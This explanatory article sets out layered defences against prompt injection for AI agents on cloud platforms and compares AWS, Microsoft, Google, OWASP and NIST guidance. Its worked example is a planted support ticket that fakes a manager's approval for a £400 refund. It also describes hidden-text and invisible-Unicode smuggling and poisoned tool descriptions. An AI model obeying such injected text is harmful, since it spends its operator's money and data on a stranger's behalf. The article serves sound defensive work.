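# Layered defences and input validation for AI agents on cloud platforms

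## How do injected instructions reach an agent running in the cloud?

An AI agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads text, requests an action, reads the result, and continues until it has finished the task. Businesses host agents on cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, where an agent may search documents, query databases, send email or move money. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, and the model carries them out as though its operator had written them. No known technique makes a model immune to this attack. Operators therefore surround the model with several controls, so that if one misses an injected instruction, another can stop it. Security engineers call this defence in depth.

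### One agent, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent, and a staff member asks it each morning to deal with the new tickets. The agent has tools to read tickets, look up orders, issue refunds and send email.

The runtime (the ordinary program that drives the loop) first assembles the model's context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, including the refund policy, followed by descriptions of the four tools and the staff member's request. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, to read ticket 4127. The runtime fetches the ticket, adds its text to the context and runs the model again. The model then outputs a call to read the matching order and, once the order is in its context, a call to refund £40. The runtime passes the refund request to the payment service under the shop's credentials and adds the confirmation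 to the context. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the same cycle as thought, action and observation, repeated until the task ends.

A stranger's text enters this loop when the ticket arrives, and the agent uses the shop's credentials two steps later, with only the model in between. If ticket 4127 also contains a passage addressed to whatever software is handling it, claiming that a manager has approved a refund of £400, the model may request that refund. The payment service then pays, because the request is well formed and comes from an authorised client.

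Telling the agent to disregard everything customers write would not work, because some of it should affect the outcome. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses authority to separate attacks from legitimate text. It distinguishes bystanders, whose text the agent merely comes across, from participants, whose text the task needs. Bystanders have no authority to direct the agent, and participants have only limited authority. For example, a job candidate may claim expertise in security in a CV, but may not order the recruiter to hire them or assert that the personnel department has agreed. By the same test, the shop's customer may report a broken parcel but may not grant a manager's approval. A false report of damage is ordinary fraud, which a defence against injection will not catch. Whether a sentence counts as an attack therefore depends on who wrote it and what that person is entitled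 to decide, and often neither can be determined from the words alone.

The staff member's request also affects whether an attack succeeds. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted user requests by how much they leave open and found that attacks succeed far more often when the user names no action and asks the agent to do whatever the content calls for. "Deal with the new tickets" is such a request.

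### Direct and indirect injection, and the surfaces

In direct prompt injection, the person using the agent types the adversarial instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the agent reads while working for someone other than the attacker. The passage in ticket 4127 is an indirect injection because the user is an innocent member of staff. If the shop let customers chat with the same agent, the same passage typed by a customer would be a direct injection. In jailbreaking, a related attack with a different aim, a user tries to make a model produce prohibited content.

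A plain text file is enough to carry an indirect injection, and an attacker can also hide the words from human readers, for instance as white text on a white page (Microsoft, 2025, *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*).

An input surface is any path by which text reaches the agent's context. AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP01 Multi-layer input validation and prompt injection defense* lists five. In the shop they would look like this:

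| Input surface | In the support agent | Who could have written the text |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | The morning request | Staff, or customers if they have a chat window |
| Tool outputs | Tickets and order records | Any customer, down to the delivery note on an order |
| Retrieved external content | A courier's tracking page, a product manual | The site's owner, or anyone who can post there |
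| Messages from other agents | A summary from a fraud-checking agent | Whoever wrote the text behind the summary |
| Stored memory | Notes the agent kept from earlier tickets | Any customer whose ticket left a trace |

According to AWS, teams most commonly overlook retrieved external content as an attack surface, typically because they check only what users type. The fourth row, messages from other agents, is also easy to underrate. Such a message looks internal but may paraphrase text written by an outsider, so AWS's *Design principles* warns, "The agent itself is not a trust boundary."

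These five routes are not a complete list. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, study tool descriptions, the short texts that describe to a model what each tool does. When a shop adds a tool from an outside supplier, the supplier's description enters the context before the agent has read any tickets.

### One stream of tokens

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words turned into numbers, and predicts the next one. The parts of an agent's context carry very different authority, from the developer's policy to a customer's complaint, but the runtime has to combine them into a single sequence. It does this with a chat template, which inserts special markers to show where the developer's text, the user's text and each tool result begin and end. Hofer and colleagues explain that only these markers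 separate the parts. The model processes all the parts through the same mechanism, and what it learned in training about following instructions applies to an instruction anywhere in the sequence.

This problem tends to remind programmers of an older one, SQL injection. Websites use the language SQL to query their databases. A carelessly written site builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can close off the input field and add a command of their own, which the database runs. A parameterised query prevents this. The developer sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the database works out what the command does before it accepts the visitor's input as a value for the slot. The command's structure is fixed by then, so the input can't alter it.

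The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers it misleading to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. That defence works because databases already treat commands and values differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token. Developers can mark untrusted text, train the model to give it less weight, or screen it with a detector, but each method tries to add a distinction that the model lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

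He proposes a different comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the designer should assume that the trick will sometimes work and ask what damage it could do. The worst case is equivalent to giving the attacker direct use of the agent's tools. He recommends a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should drop to that party's privileges. In the shop, a model that has just read a customer's ticket could then request a refund, as the customer can, but could not grant one. If the remaining risk is intolerable, he adds, a language model may not be suitable for the job.

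David C bases this argument on how present models work and words it as a likelihood. It doesn't establish how often injections succeed, and it would be consistent with a model that resisted all but one attack in a thousand. It does mean that the model's good behaviour can't be treated as a guarantee. A failure rate of one in a thousand is tolerable for accidents but too high when an attacker can submit tickets all day.

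### What the cloud adds

An agent on a cloud platform has the same weakness as a support agent on a laptop with one password, but it can reach much more. It runs under a managed identity, an account that the platform creates for software and that administrators give permissions to. These permissions can be far broader than the job needs. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, deployed an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform and found that the Google-managed account associated with it had excessive permissions by default. According to TechRadar's *Vertex AI 'double agent' flaw exposes customer data and Google's internal code*, an attacker who hijacked such an agent could move on to the customer's Cloud Storage, and Google now urges customers to replace the default account with their own. The finding doesn't measure how easily an attacker could hijack an agent.

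The second addition is the number of connected services, since cloud agents call databases, document stores, ticketing systems and one another. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* (2026) notes that each boundary with a tool is a potential place for injection. Some of these services store text from people who have no account with the business. A web server's log, for example, records whatever a visitor's browser sends, and Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) describes a flaw, since fixed, through which such log text could inject instructions into Google's Gemini Cloud Assist. Storage that accepts uploads from the public carries the same risk. The business holds these logs and files, and administrators are used to thinking of them as internal, but outsiders can supply their contents.

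### Two kinds of control

Microsoft divides defences into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes attacks less likely to succeed but may miss any given one. Examples include an injection detector, which is a classifier that scores text for signs of prompt injection, and an instruction telling the model to ignore orders inside tickets. A deterministic defence is ordinary code or infrastructure that always gives the same result for the same request. If the payment service is set to reject any refund larger than the original payment, it will do so regardless of the wording of a ticket.

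A deterministic rule is not sufficient on its own. The same rule will let through a fraudulent £40 refund on a £40 order every time, because it doesn't check why the model requested the refund. AWS still recommends starting with deterministic controls outside the model, because it says language models are "not security enforcement mechanisms", and David C gives the same advice.

Defence in depth combines the two, and AWS, Microsoft and Google each recommend a set of layers on this plan. In its guidance on security concepts for agents, AWS assumes that any layer may already have failed. Two detectors that each miss one injection in ten will together miss one in a hundred only if their misses are independent, and a phrasing that gets past one may well get past both. A detector and a refund limit are a better pair because they fail for unrelated reasons.

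### How researchers measure a defence

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal comes about: the money moves, the email goes out. It means little without knowing how many tries the attacker had. Hofer and colleagues report that their strongest automated attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 at a rate of about 5%, and at 30% when they counted a success in any of four independent attempts. (Four tries at 5% can yield at most 20%, so the two figures probably do not describe exactly the same runs. The direction is plain enough.)

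How often an injection succeeds also depends on where the model reads it. Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models by placing the same text, byte for byte, in either a tool's output or its description. Attacks on Gemini-3-Flash succeeded in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% in the output and 6.8% in the description. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was safer depended on where the text was placed. Testing outputs alone understated the higher of a model's two rates by 9.1 percentage points on average but only 1.4 at the median, because a few models accounted for most of the difference.

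Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the defence switched on. An agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but no utility. Detectors also have a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts they flag. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate can overwhelm the staff who handle alerts. If the shop receives 10,000 tickets a day and five contain injections, a detector that catches four of the five and flags 1% of the harmless tickets will produce about 100 false alarms and four real ones. AWS warns that teams often respond to false alarms by weakening the filter or turning it off.

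The standard test bed for these measures is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency, and a bank. The agent gets an everyday task, such as paying the bill in a certain file. The benchmark plants text in the data the agent must read for the task, and that text pushes a different goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. When the run ends, ordinary code checks the state of the simulation to see whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker got the money. The benchmark does not use a second language model as judge, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge as well.

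The first version combined 97 user tasks with the attacker goals for each setting, which gave 629 test cases. *SecOPD* (2026) counts 949 in version 1.2.1, so percentages from different papers may be based on different sets of test cases. Papers usually report three measures: utility without attacks, utility under attack, and attack success rate. As *SecOPD* reports them, the last two can both be high, because an agent can pay the user's bill and then also send money to the attacker. The measures are more informative together. In the 2024 experiments, adding a detector cut the attack success rate to 8%, but its false positives significantly reduced the ordinary work the agent completed.

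According to Wang and colleagues, AgentDojo remains the most popular benchmark for indirect injection, but it is small and its simulations are simple. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) criticise its tasks because only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan based on what it reads, and the data rarely contain instructions that the agent should follow. A defence that ignores every instruction in outside text therefore loses very few points. In the shop, the same defence would do worse because it would ignore tickets asking for the replacement to go to a new address, and those requests are usually honest.

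The benchmark's designers meant others to add adaptive attacks, which are built against the particular defence under test, but Ma and colleagues observe that most studies of defences run only the fixed injection texts that come with it. In their tests, the detector PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but let through 28% of attacks when a language model rewrote the texts after seeing which ones worked.

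## Which layers do AWS, Microsoft and Google recommend?

AWS, Microsoft and Google tell customers to plan for injections that succeed, and none of them presents any single product, including a detector, as enough. They differ over where to begin and which text to distrust first. Google's advice comes first here because it has the simplest structure.

### Google's two layers

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) divides an agent's defences into two layers. The first is a policy engine, ordinary software that sits between the agent and its tools. When the model requests an action, the engine checks the request against written rules, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user to confirm. The rules can depend on whether the action is reversible, whether it involves money, and what the agent did earlier, such as reading untrusted data. For example, a spending rule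 can block any purchase over $500 and require the user's confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500. Another rule can stop the agent from emailing outsiders just after it has processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves.

Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write rules for every action a versatile agent might take. A rule like the shop's refund limit also doesn't take into account why the agent is acting. If an agent reads a document and then sends an email, it may be sending the summary that the user asked for or leaking the document to a thief, and a simple rule can't easily distinguish the two. The spending rule, if it checks each purchase separately, will let through ten purchases of $99.

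The second layer uses models to handle cases that fixed rules cannot. Developers can train the agent's model on examples of attacks, add small classifiers that look for signs of attack in inputs and outputs, or have a model predict whether a proposed plan will lead to a bad outcome. These defences can respond to context and to attacks that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but they can also fail unpredictably. Díaz and colleagues consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions.

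In the same paper, Google asks that every agent have identifiable human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. The usual principle of least privilege gives an account only the permissions its job needs. Google goes further and wants permissions to change with the task, so that an agent can't delete files while helping with creative writing. But something has to decide what the current task is, and if a model does so after reading a stranger's text, the stranger may be able to influence the permissions.

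The paper names no Google Cloud products, so a customer has to work out which service could play which part.

### Microsoft's ten measures

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* is a design pattern, a general solution that developers adapt to their own systems. It lists ten measures, two of which deal with the text itself. Prompt Shields is Microsoft's injection detector, and Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions.

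Four more measures concern the agent's behaviour. Plan drift detection looks for steps that depart from the task, and critic agents audit inputs and outputs as the agent works. Tool chain analysis blocks risky sequences of tool calls, and guardrails inside the agent's skills catch threats that the other defences missed. Another three measures limit what a hijacked agent could do. Information flow control labels data by origin and keeps untrusted text away from important decisions. The agent also receives as few privileges as possible and loses each one after use. The tenth measure is to ask the user before taking a risky action.

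Microsoft considers traditional input validation insufficient and tells designers to expect some attacks to succeed, because a model can't separate user input from external content. In its 2025 article, Microsoft compares this approach to how it handles memory bugs in ordinary software, where programmers try to avoid the bugs but the system also has protections that make a missed bug hard to exploit.

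According to the pattern, the layers require money and staff time, slow the agent down, and sometimes block legitimate actions. The pattern does not rank its ten measures, so a team that can implement only four gets little help in choosing them. The 2025 article is more helpful for this choice. In it, Microsoft classes Prompt Shields and Spotlighting as probabilistic defences, and access permissions as deterministic. Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible, but says that deterministic detection of injections is still an open research problem.

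### AWS, from filters to a "security box"

AWS spreads its advice over several documents that begin in different places. In the chapter on input validation of its Prescriptive Guidance for agents, AWS starts with what users type, which it calls the "primary attack vector", and recommends four measures:

- Run suites of test prompts, harmless ones as well as attacks, at every release or change of configuration, and keep the results for comparison.
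- Apply Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's filtering service, to every call to a model on its Bedrock platform, with the prompt attack filter switched on.
- Log prompts and watch how often the filter blocks or masks something, since a rise may mean that someone is probing the system.
- Clean user input in ordinary code before the model sees it, by removing unneeded Unicode characters and phrases that direct the model to ignore its instructions.

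The cleaning step is deterministic, but it guarantees little. Removing invisible characters prevents attackers from using them to hide text, but attackers can still avoid a list of forbidden phrases by choosing different words. The passage in ticket 4127 could work without any such phrase, because it only claims that a manager has approved a refund.

The Well-Architected Agentic AI Lens, AWS's guide for reviewing the design of agents, covers more ground. In practice AGENTSEC08-BP01, AWS asks developers to list every input surface, name the control that covers it and flag any surface without one. They can set up one guardrail and apply it at each boundary, so the shop would pass tickets and courier pages through the filter that checks its chat messages. AWS advises blocking suspected prompt attacks even when the filter has low confidence. (A team that calls the filter directly in this way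 must build its own logging, because the results don't reach AWS's monitoring service automatically.)

The Lens also recommends that agents fetch content only from approved sources where feasible. This would keep out an unknown website but not ticket 4127, since the shop's own ticketing system would be on any list of approved sources.

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry how to secure agents. A third document, AWS's four-principle summary of its reply, differs from the other two by starting with deterministic controls outside the model. It describes these controls as a "security box" that everything between the agent and the outside world must pass through. On Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's agent platform, the box includes isolated virtual machines, an identity for each agent, and a gateway that can inspect the arguments of a tool call before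 a written policy allows or refuses the call. Filters such as Guardrails complement the box.

In its AI Security Framework, AWS shows how filters and box should work together by following one attack through ten steps. A user asks an ordinary question and hides in it a demand for credit card numbers, supposedly from the chief executive. These are the steps:

1. The system verifies the user's identity.
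2. Firewalls inspect the incoming traffic.
3. Access rules limit which models and data the user can reach.
4. Guardrails checks the prompt.
5. A policy refuses the agent's call to the payments database.
6. Encryption keys and short-lived passwords limit what a successful query would reveal.
7. Further checks compare the answer with approved sources.
8. Guardrails removes personal data from the answer.
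9. An outbound firewall blocks traffic to unauthorised addresses.
10. Monitoring services look for unusual activity.

That example is a direct injection aimed at data, and fewer of the steps help if the injection is indirect or the target is something else. With ticket 4127, an honest member of staff logs in and makes a harmless request, so steps 1 and 2 find nothing wrong. Step 4 helps only if the shop also applies the filter to tickets, as the Lens recommends. Steps 6 to 9 protect data, but this attacker wants money. If the policy at step 5 permits refunds of that size, the only remaining defences are the filter and the chance that someone notices the payment in the monitoring. Human approval isn't one of the ten steps, although AWS recommends it elsewhere in the same framework for actions with serious consequences.

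### More autonomy, more controls

How many controls an agent needs depends on what it is allowed to do and how far it can act without a person. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* calls the first agency and the second autonomy. An agent could have access to many tools and still need approval each time it uses one.

AWS illustrates the matrix's four scopes with an agent that arranges meetings. In Scope 1, the agent cannot change anything. It looks up free times, and a person books the meeting. The controls are therefore simple and include read-only permissions, a fixed sequence of steps, checks on inputs and outputs, and hard-coded limits.

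In Scope 2, the agent can send the invitation, but only after a person approves. To protect the approval process, AWS recommends several proofs of identity for approvers, cryptographic signatures on their decisions, approvals that expire, and regular training in what the agent can do and what could go wrong.

A Scope 3 agent books the meeting itself once someone asks for one. It needs its own authenticated identity, a sandbox (an isolated environment) for running tools, a clear boundary set at the start of the task, and an automatic switch that stops it if it runs out of control. A Scope 4 agent can read a summary of an earlier meeting, see that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and book a time without being asked. For Scope 4, AWS adds continuous checks on behaviour, automatic containment, and a human override that the agent can't tamper with.

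The shop's support agent belongs in Scope 3, because an employee starts it each morning and it then issues refunds by itself. It would be in Scope 1 if it could only recommend refunds, and in Scope 2 if an employee had to approve them. Starting it automatically whenever a ticket arrives would move it to Scope 4, where a stranger controls when the agent runs as well as what it reads.

AWS advises organisations to start in Scope 1 or 2 and move up as they gain experience. Under AWS's four principles, autonomy should grow one type of operation at a time, based on the record of what the agent recommended, what people decided and what happened. The shop could let the agent send delivery updates unsupervised long before letting it pay refunds. The change should also be reversible, so that if monitoring picks up strange behaviour, the system can require approvals again while someone investigates.

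One of the matrix's two weaknesses as a guide to injection is that it sorts agents by what they can do and how independently they act, but not by who can write the content they read. An agent that issues refunds from the shop's own records of lost parcels and one that issues them from customers' tickets could both be in Scope 3, although only the second reads text that a stranger can write. A developer needs the Lens's list of input surfaces to see the difference.

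The other weakness is that the controls become less certain as the agent becomes more dangerous. For Scope 4, the matrix lists "self-adjusting boundaries" and anomaly detection based on machine learning, but under the four principles, limits should be fully specified and deterministic. AWS partly reconciles the two by saying that some fixed limits will probably remain for the foreseeable future, and that specialised agents might take over some of the others. For an agent that reads strangers' text, the fixed limits are safer to rely on because an attacker can't use that text to change them.

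### The layers side by side

The table groups the three providers' advice by layer. Deterministic measures aren't necessarily effective, as the forbidden phrases show. A dash means the measure doesn't appear in the documents described above, though the provider may recommend it elsewhere.

| Layer | AWS | Microsoft | Google | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning text in code | Remove odd characters and known override phrases | – | – | Deterministic |
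| Restricting sources | Approved domains and data sources | – | – | Deterministic |
| Detecting injections | Bedrock Guardrails | Prompt Shields | Small classifier models | Probabilistic |
| Helping the model recognise untrusted text | – | Spotlighting, hardened system prompts | Delimiters and role tags, training on attacks | Probabilistic |
| Watching plans and behaviour | Behavioural monitoring, GuardDuty | Plan drift detection, critic agents | Models that predict harmful plans | Mostly probabilistic |
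| Authorising tool calls | AgentCore Gateway and AgentCore Policy | Tool chain analysis, guardrails inside skills | Policy engine | Deterministic at AWS and Google; Microsoft doesn't specify |
| Identity and privileges | AgentCore Identity, IAM, temporary credentials | Least privilege, short-lived privileges | Separate agent identities, permissions that follow the task | Deterministic once someone has set the permissions |
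| Tracking untrusted data | – | Information flow control | Rules that consider what the agent has just read | Deterministic |
| Isolating execution | AgentCore Runtime | – | Sandboxing | Deterministic |
| Stopping leaks on the way out | Network Firewall, Guardrails on outputs | Blocking known leak routes, such as images loaded from outside addresses | Cleaning output before display | Deterministic, except Guardrails |
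| Human approval | High-consequence actions | Risky actions | Critical or irreversible actions | A person decides |
| Logging and testing | CloudTrail, CloudWatch, test suites | Continuous monitoring | Secure logs, regression tests, simulated attacks | Finds failures, mostly afterwards |

### Where the advice differs

AWS's two statements about inputs can both be true. Attackers may use user messages most, while developers most often forget to check retrieved content. But a team that followed only the Prescriptive Guidance on cleaning inputs would clean what staff type into the shop's agent, and staff are the people least likely to attack it. The same chapter also recommends tests for poisoned context and for injections that spread between agents, so a team that also ran those tests would have a fair chance of discovering that retrieved content was unchecked.

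AWS gives no counts to support either statement. Microsoft's 2025 article ranks indirect injection among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities that people report to the company, but it gives no figure either. What researchers report may also differ from what criminals do. The answer depends on the agent. A public chatbot that reads nothing from outside can be attacked this way only by its users, while for the shop's agent the tickets matter most.

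Microsoft's view that traditional validation is insufficient is largely consistent with AWS's advice not to depend on prompts and filters alone. The providers differ more on how much they expect of deterministic limits. AWS says that manipulating the model cannot bypass the controls in its security box. This is true of actions the controls forbid, but they permit the action in Google's example of the email sent after reading a document. Google's account is more complete on this point because it explains why a customer with a reliable first layer would still want a fallible second one.

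The companies also disagree about human approval. Microsoft calls it the last line of defence. AWS warns that people who must approve everything start to approve by reflex, and it wants to reserve approval for actions with serious consequences. If one in ten of the shop's 10,000 daily tickets led to a refund and a careful check took 30 seconds, approvals would take more than eight hours a day, and somebody doing nothing else would soon stop reading closely. Google's spending rule seems a workable compromise because it allows small payments, blocks large ones and sends only those in between to a person.

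### What the documents leave out

None of the three providers states in this guidance how often its recommended layers stop an injection, or how much legitimate work the agent still completes with them in place. AWS describes Guardrails as potentially "highly effective" against prompt injection. Microsoft expects layered defences to reduce successful attacks significantly, and Díaz and colleagues write that model-based defences significantly increase the difficulty and cost for attackers. The only accuracy figure in AWS's framework, up to 99%, is for a tool that checks answers for fabricated statements.

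In its Prescriptive Guidance, AWS asks customers to establish their own detection rates and thresholds for false positives. This makes sense because a filter may perform differently on parcel complaints and on legal contracts. But customers choosing between products need some figures before they build anything. Microsoft comes closest to providing them, by referring readers of its 2025 article to a research paper that evaluates Spotlighting.

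The guidance also includes little about how the layers fail together. AWS writes that each of its ten steps independently helps against the attack, but it reports no test against an attacker who knew about all ten. Without such a test, a customer can't tell whether a second detector would add much to the first. The documents are better evidence of what the providers consider good design than of how well it works, and AWS and Microsoft sell many of the products they recommend.

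### OWASP and NIST

Two outside bodies offer a partial check on this advice. One is OWASP, an open-source security community that publishes lists of the main software risks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces its list for agents, released in December 2025. Hijacking of an agent's goals, for instance through hidden prompts, comes first, followed by misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, and supply chain risks. Poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents are further down the list.

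Most of these risks have a counterpart in the providers' layers, but two entries show weaknesses in them. The supply-chain entry covers components that an agent picks up while running, such as outside tools. Google's paper warns that such tools may come with deceptive descriptions, which AWS's list of input surfaces omits. The other entry describes people who approve harmful actions because the agent's explanation is confident and polished. This is a problem for any design that treats the user as the last line of defence, since a hijacked agent may also write the explanation that the user reads before approving an action.

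OWASP isn't fully independent of the providers. Its expert reviewers for the agentic list included AWS and Microsoft staff, among them Matt Saner, who co-wrote AWS's scoping matrix. Some agreement between the documents is therefore unsurprising.

OWASP (2026) more recently updated its separate list for applications built on language models, releasing a new edition in September together with an Agent Control Standard. Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that excessive agency, or giving a system more power than it should have, rose from sixth place to third. The change fits the providers' emphasis on permissions. In November the OWASP community added *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a guide for developers that covers architecture, access control, runtime protection and testing.

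NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it launched a programme to develop standards for agents, as SiliconANGLE reports in *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Its clearest advice so far concerns identity. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presents ten tenets, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Systems should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions and record its actions in a log it can't alter.

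NIST also holds that "guardrails alone are insufficient", a view similar to the one behind AWS's security box and Google's policy engine. It concedes that existing standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet, and it plans a practice guide based on demonstrations. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a separate draft from 9 November, sets out common terms for attacks on AI systems and the defences against them.

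In October three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but companies that deploy agents can use them too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies recommend least privilege, single-use infrastructure, and a monitored gateway that lets agents reach only listed network addresses. The agencies define a "control incident" as covering only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. If the shop's agent paid out £400 because of ticket 4127, that definition would not cover the payment, and the shop would presumably have to treat it as an ordinary security incident.

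## What can strict validation of inputs and tool arguments stop?

The shop's refund limit is a rule about a single number. Ordinary code can apply similar rules to nearly everything that passes through an agent, including the characters in a ticket, the arguments of a tool call and the notes the agent saves for later. Programmers call this input validation, and how much it stops depends on how narrowly they can describe a legitimate value. An order number is a short string in a fixed pattern, so it has no room for an instruction. But a complaint can contain almost anything, so a rule strict enough to keep out every instruction would also reject complaints from honest customers.

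AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* describes five levels of maturity for such checks. A team at the lowest level validates at most direct user messages. It trusts tool outputs, retrieved content, messages between agents and stored memory, which AWS calls "the most commonly targeted vectors".

### Characters that nobody sees

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a range of 128 called the tag block, which contains invisible counterparts of ordinary letters and punctuation. Phones and browsers use it to draw the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. An attacker can use tag characters to write a whole sentence that a person won't see but a model may read and act on. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* gives the example of an email that looks harmless but hides an instruction to delete the inbox of anyone who asks for a summary.

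Removing these characters takes a few lines of code, but a filter that goes through the text only once fails in Java. Java stores each tag character as two halves, and an attacker can nest one pair of halves inside another. When the filter deletes the inner pair, the outer halves join to form a new tag character. AWS's version also deletes stray halves and repeats the pass until the text stops changing. In Python a single pass is enough, but AWS still removes stray halves there because many models can piece them together. The filtering also turns the three flags into plain black ones in the text the model receives.

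In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) inserted invisible instructions into trivia questions and counted how often five models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the hidden answer instead of the true one. Without tools or hints, no model did so more than 1.1% of the time. With a Python tool but no hint, the rates ranged from 0 to 11%. When the system prompt also explained how to decode the text, the rates reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding, because the models wrote a program to decode it. A customer who can only write tickets cannot put that explanation in the system prompt, so the low rates are the relevant ones for ticket 4127. The supplier of an outside tool might be able to give the model the explanation through the tool's description.

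Graves also encoded instructions in zero-width characters, which are outside the tag block. Some Indian scripts use zero-width joiners to form letters correctly, and many emoji depend on them, so he recommends that filters remove only the specific patterns that encodings produce.

Unicode often has several ways to write the same character, which normalisation reduces to one. The NFKC form, for example, turns the full-width Latin letters used in Japanese typesetting into ordinary ones. Code should normalise text before it applies any other check, or an attacker can pick a spelling that the check doesn't recognise. But normalisation won't turn a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin letter it resembles. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* warns that such lookalikes and base64-encoded instructions get past keyword filters, but a model can still interpret them.

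After this cleaning, an employee who reviews a ticket sees more or less what the agent sees. That makes human review more useful.

### Schemas for tool arguments

The arguments of a tool call are easier to describe than the text of a ticket. A schema is a machine-readable list of the fields a request may contain, with the type and limits of each. For the shop's refund tool, the schema could require an order number in the shop's format, a positive amount with two decimal places, and a reason from a fixed list, such as "damaged", "lost" or "wrong item".

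AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends enforcing the schema more than once. On Bedrock, the strict setting for tools enforces it while the model writes the call, by ruling out tokens that would break the schema. The developer also forbids extra properties, so the model can't add a field the schema doesn't list. The tool's own code then checks the arguments again before acting on them, and can check facts unavailable to the model, such as whether an order exists and how much the customer paid. Gateway rules can check the arguments a third time, and because they are outside the tool's code, administrators can change a business rule without redeploying the tool.

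According to AWS, a common mistake is to validate user input but not the tool arguments that the model produces, on the assumption that the model won't produce bad ones. If an agent reads tickets, a stranger may have influenced those arguments through what they wrote in a ticket.

The £400 refund in ticket 4127 satisfies the schema, so the refund limit has to stop it, but the limit allows the refund if the order really cost £400. If the ticket instead asks the agent to send the money to a different bank account, the call fails if the tool has no account field and always refunds the original card. Leaving a field out is often a stronger defence than validating it. Similarly, an email tool can take an order number instead of an address and let code look up the customer, so no wording in a ticket can add a stranger to the recipients.

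Length limits offer only partial protection against injection, because a malicious instruction can be shorter than a legitimate message. AWS recommends them mainly to stop oversized requests from exhausting the system. It also recommends limiting the length of tool results and logging any truncation, so that an agent doesn't reason from an incomplete result unnoticed.

AWS advises raising an alarm when the rate of failed checks climbs, since the cause may be an attack or a badly configured tool. The error returned to the agent should give only the category of failure. A raw error message may reveal internal details of the system, which an attacker who can influence the agent could use in the next attempt.

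The code has to check an allowlist of sources just as strictly, by comparing the exact host name. If the shop lets its agent fetch pages only from two couriers, a check that looks for a courier's name anywhere in the address would also accept a longer address that contains it, and anyone can register one. Even an allowed courier's page may display a delivery note that the attacker typed.

### Google's warranty-claim system

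Kannan, Sizemore and Herriford, in *Building secure multi-agent systems on Google Cloud*, show how these checks fit into a whole application. A customer whose appliance has broken describes the problem in a free-text form. The system works out what is wrong, checks the warranty and prepares a replacement, which an employee approves with a click. Three agents share the work:

- The Case Manager reads the customer's text, after Google's injection detector has screened it, and decides what should happen next. It can't query the database or call outside services.
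- The Data Vault Agent is the only one with access to the sales and warranty tables, which are in Google's BigQuery database. It is supposed to receive just a serial number, and it returns a status such as "Covered" or "Expired".
- The Logistics Liaison creates shipping labels and emails for covered claims, sends discount offers for expired ones, and passes suspicious ones to fraud staff. It can't query the database.

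The division limits what a successful injection can do. If the customer's text hijacks the Case Manager, the attacker controls an agent that can't read a record or print a label itself, and has to send messages to the other two agents to get either done.

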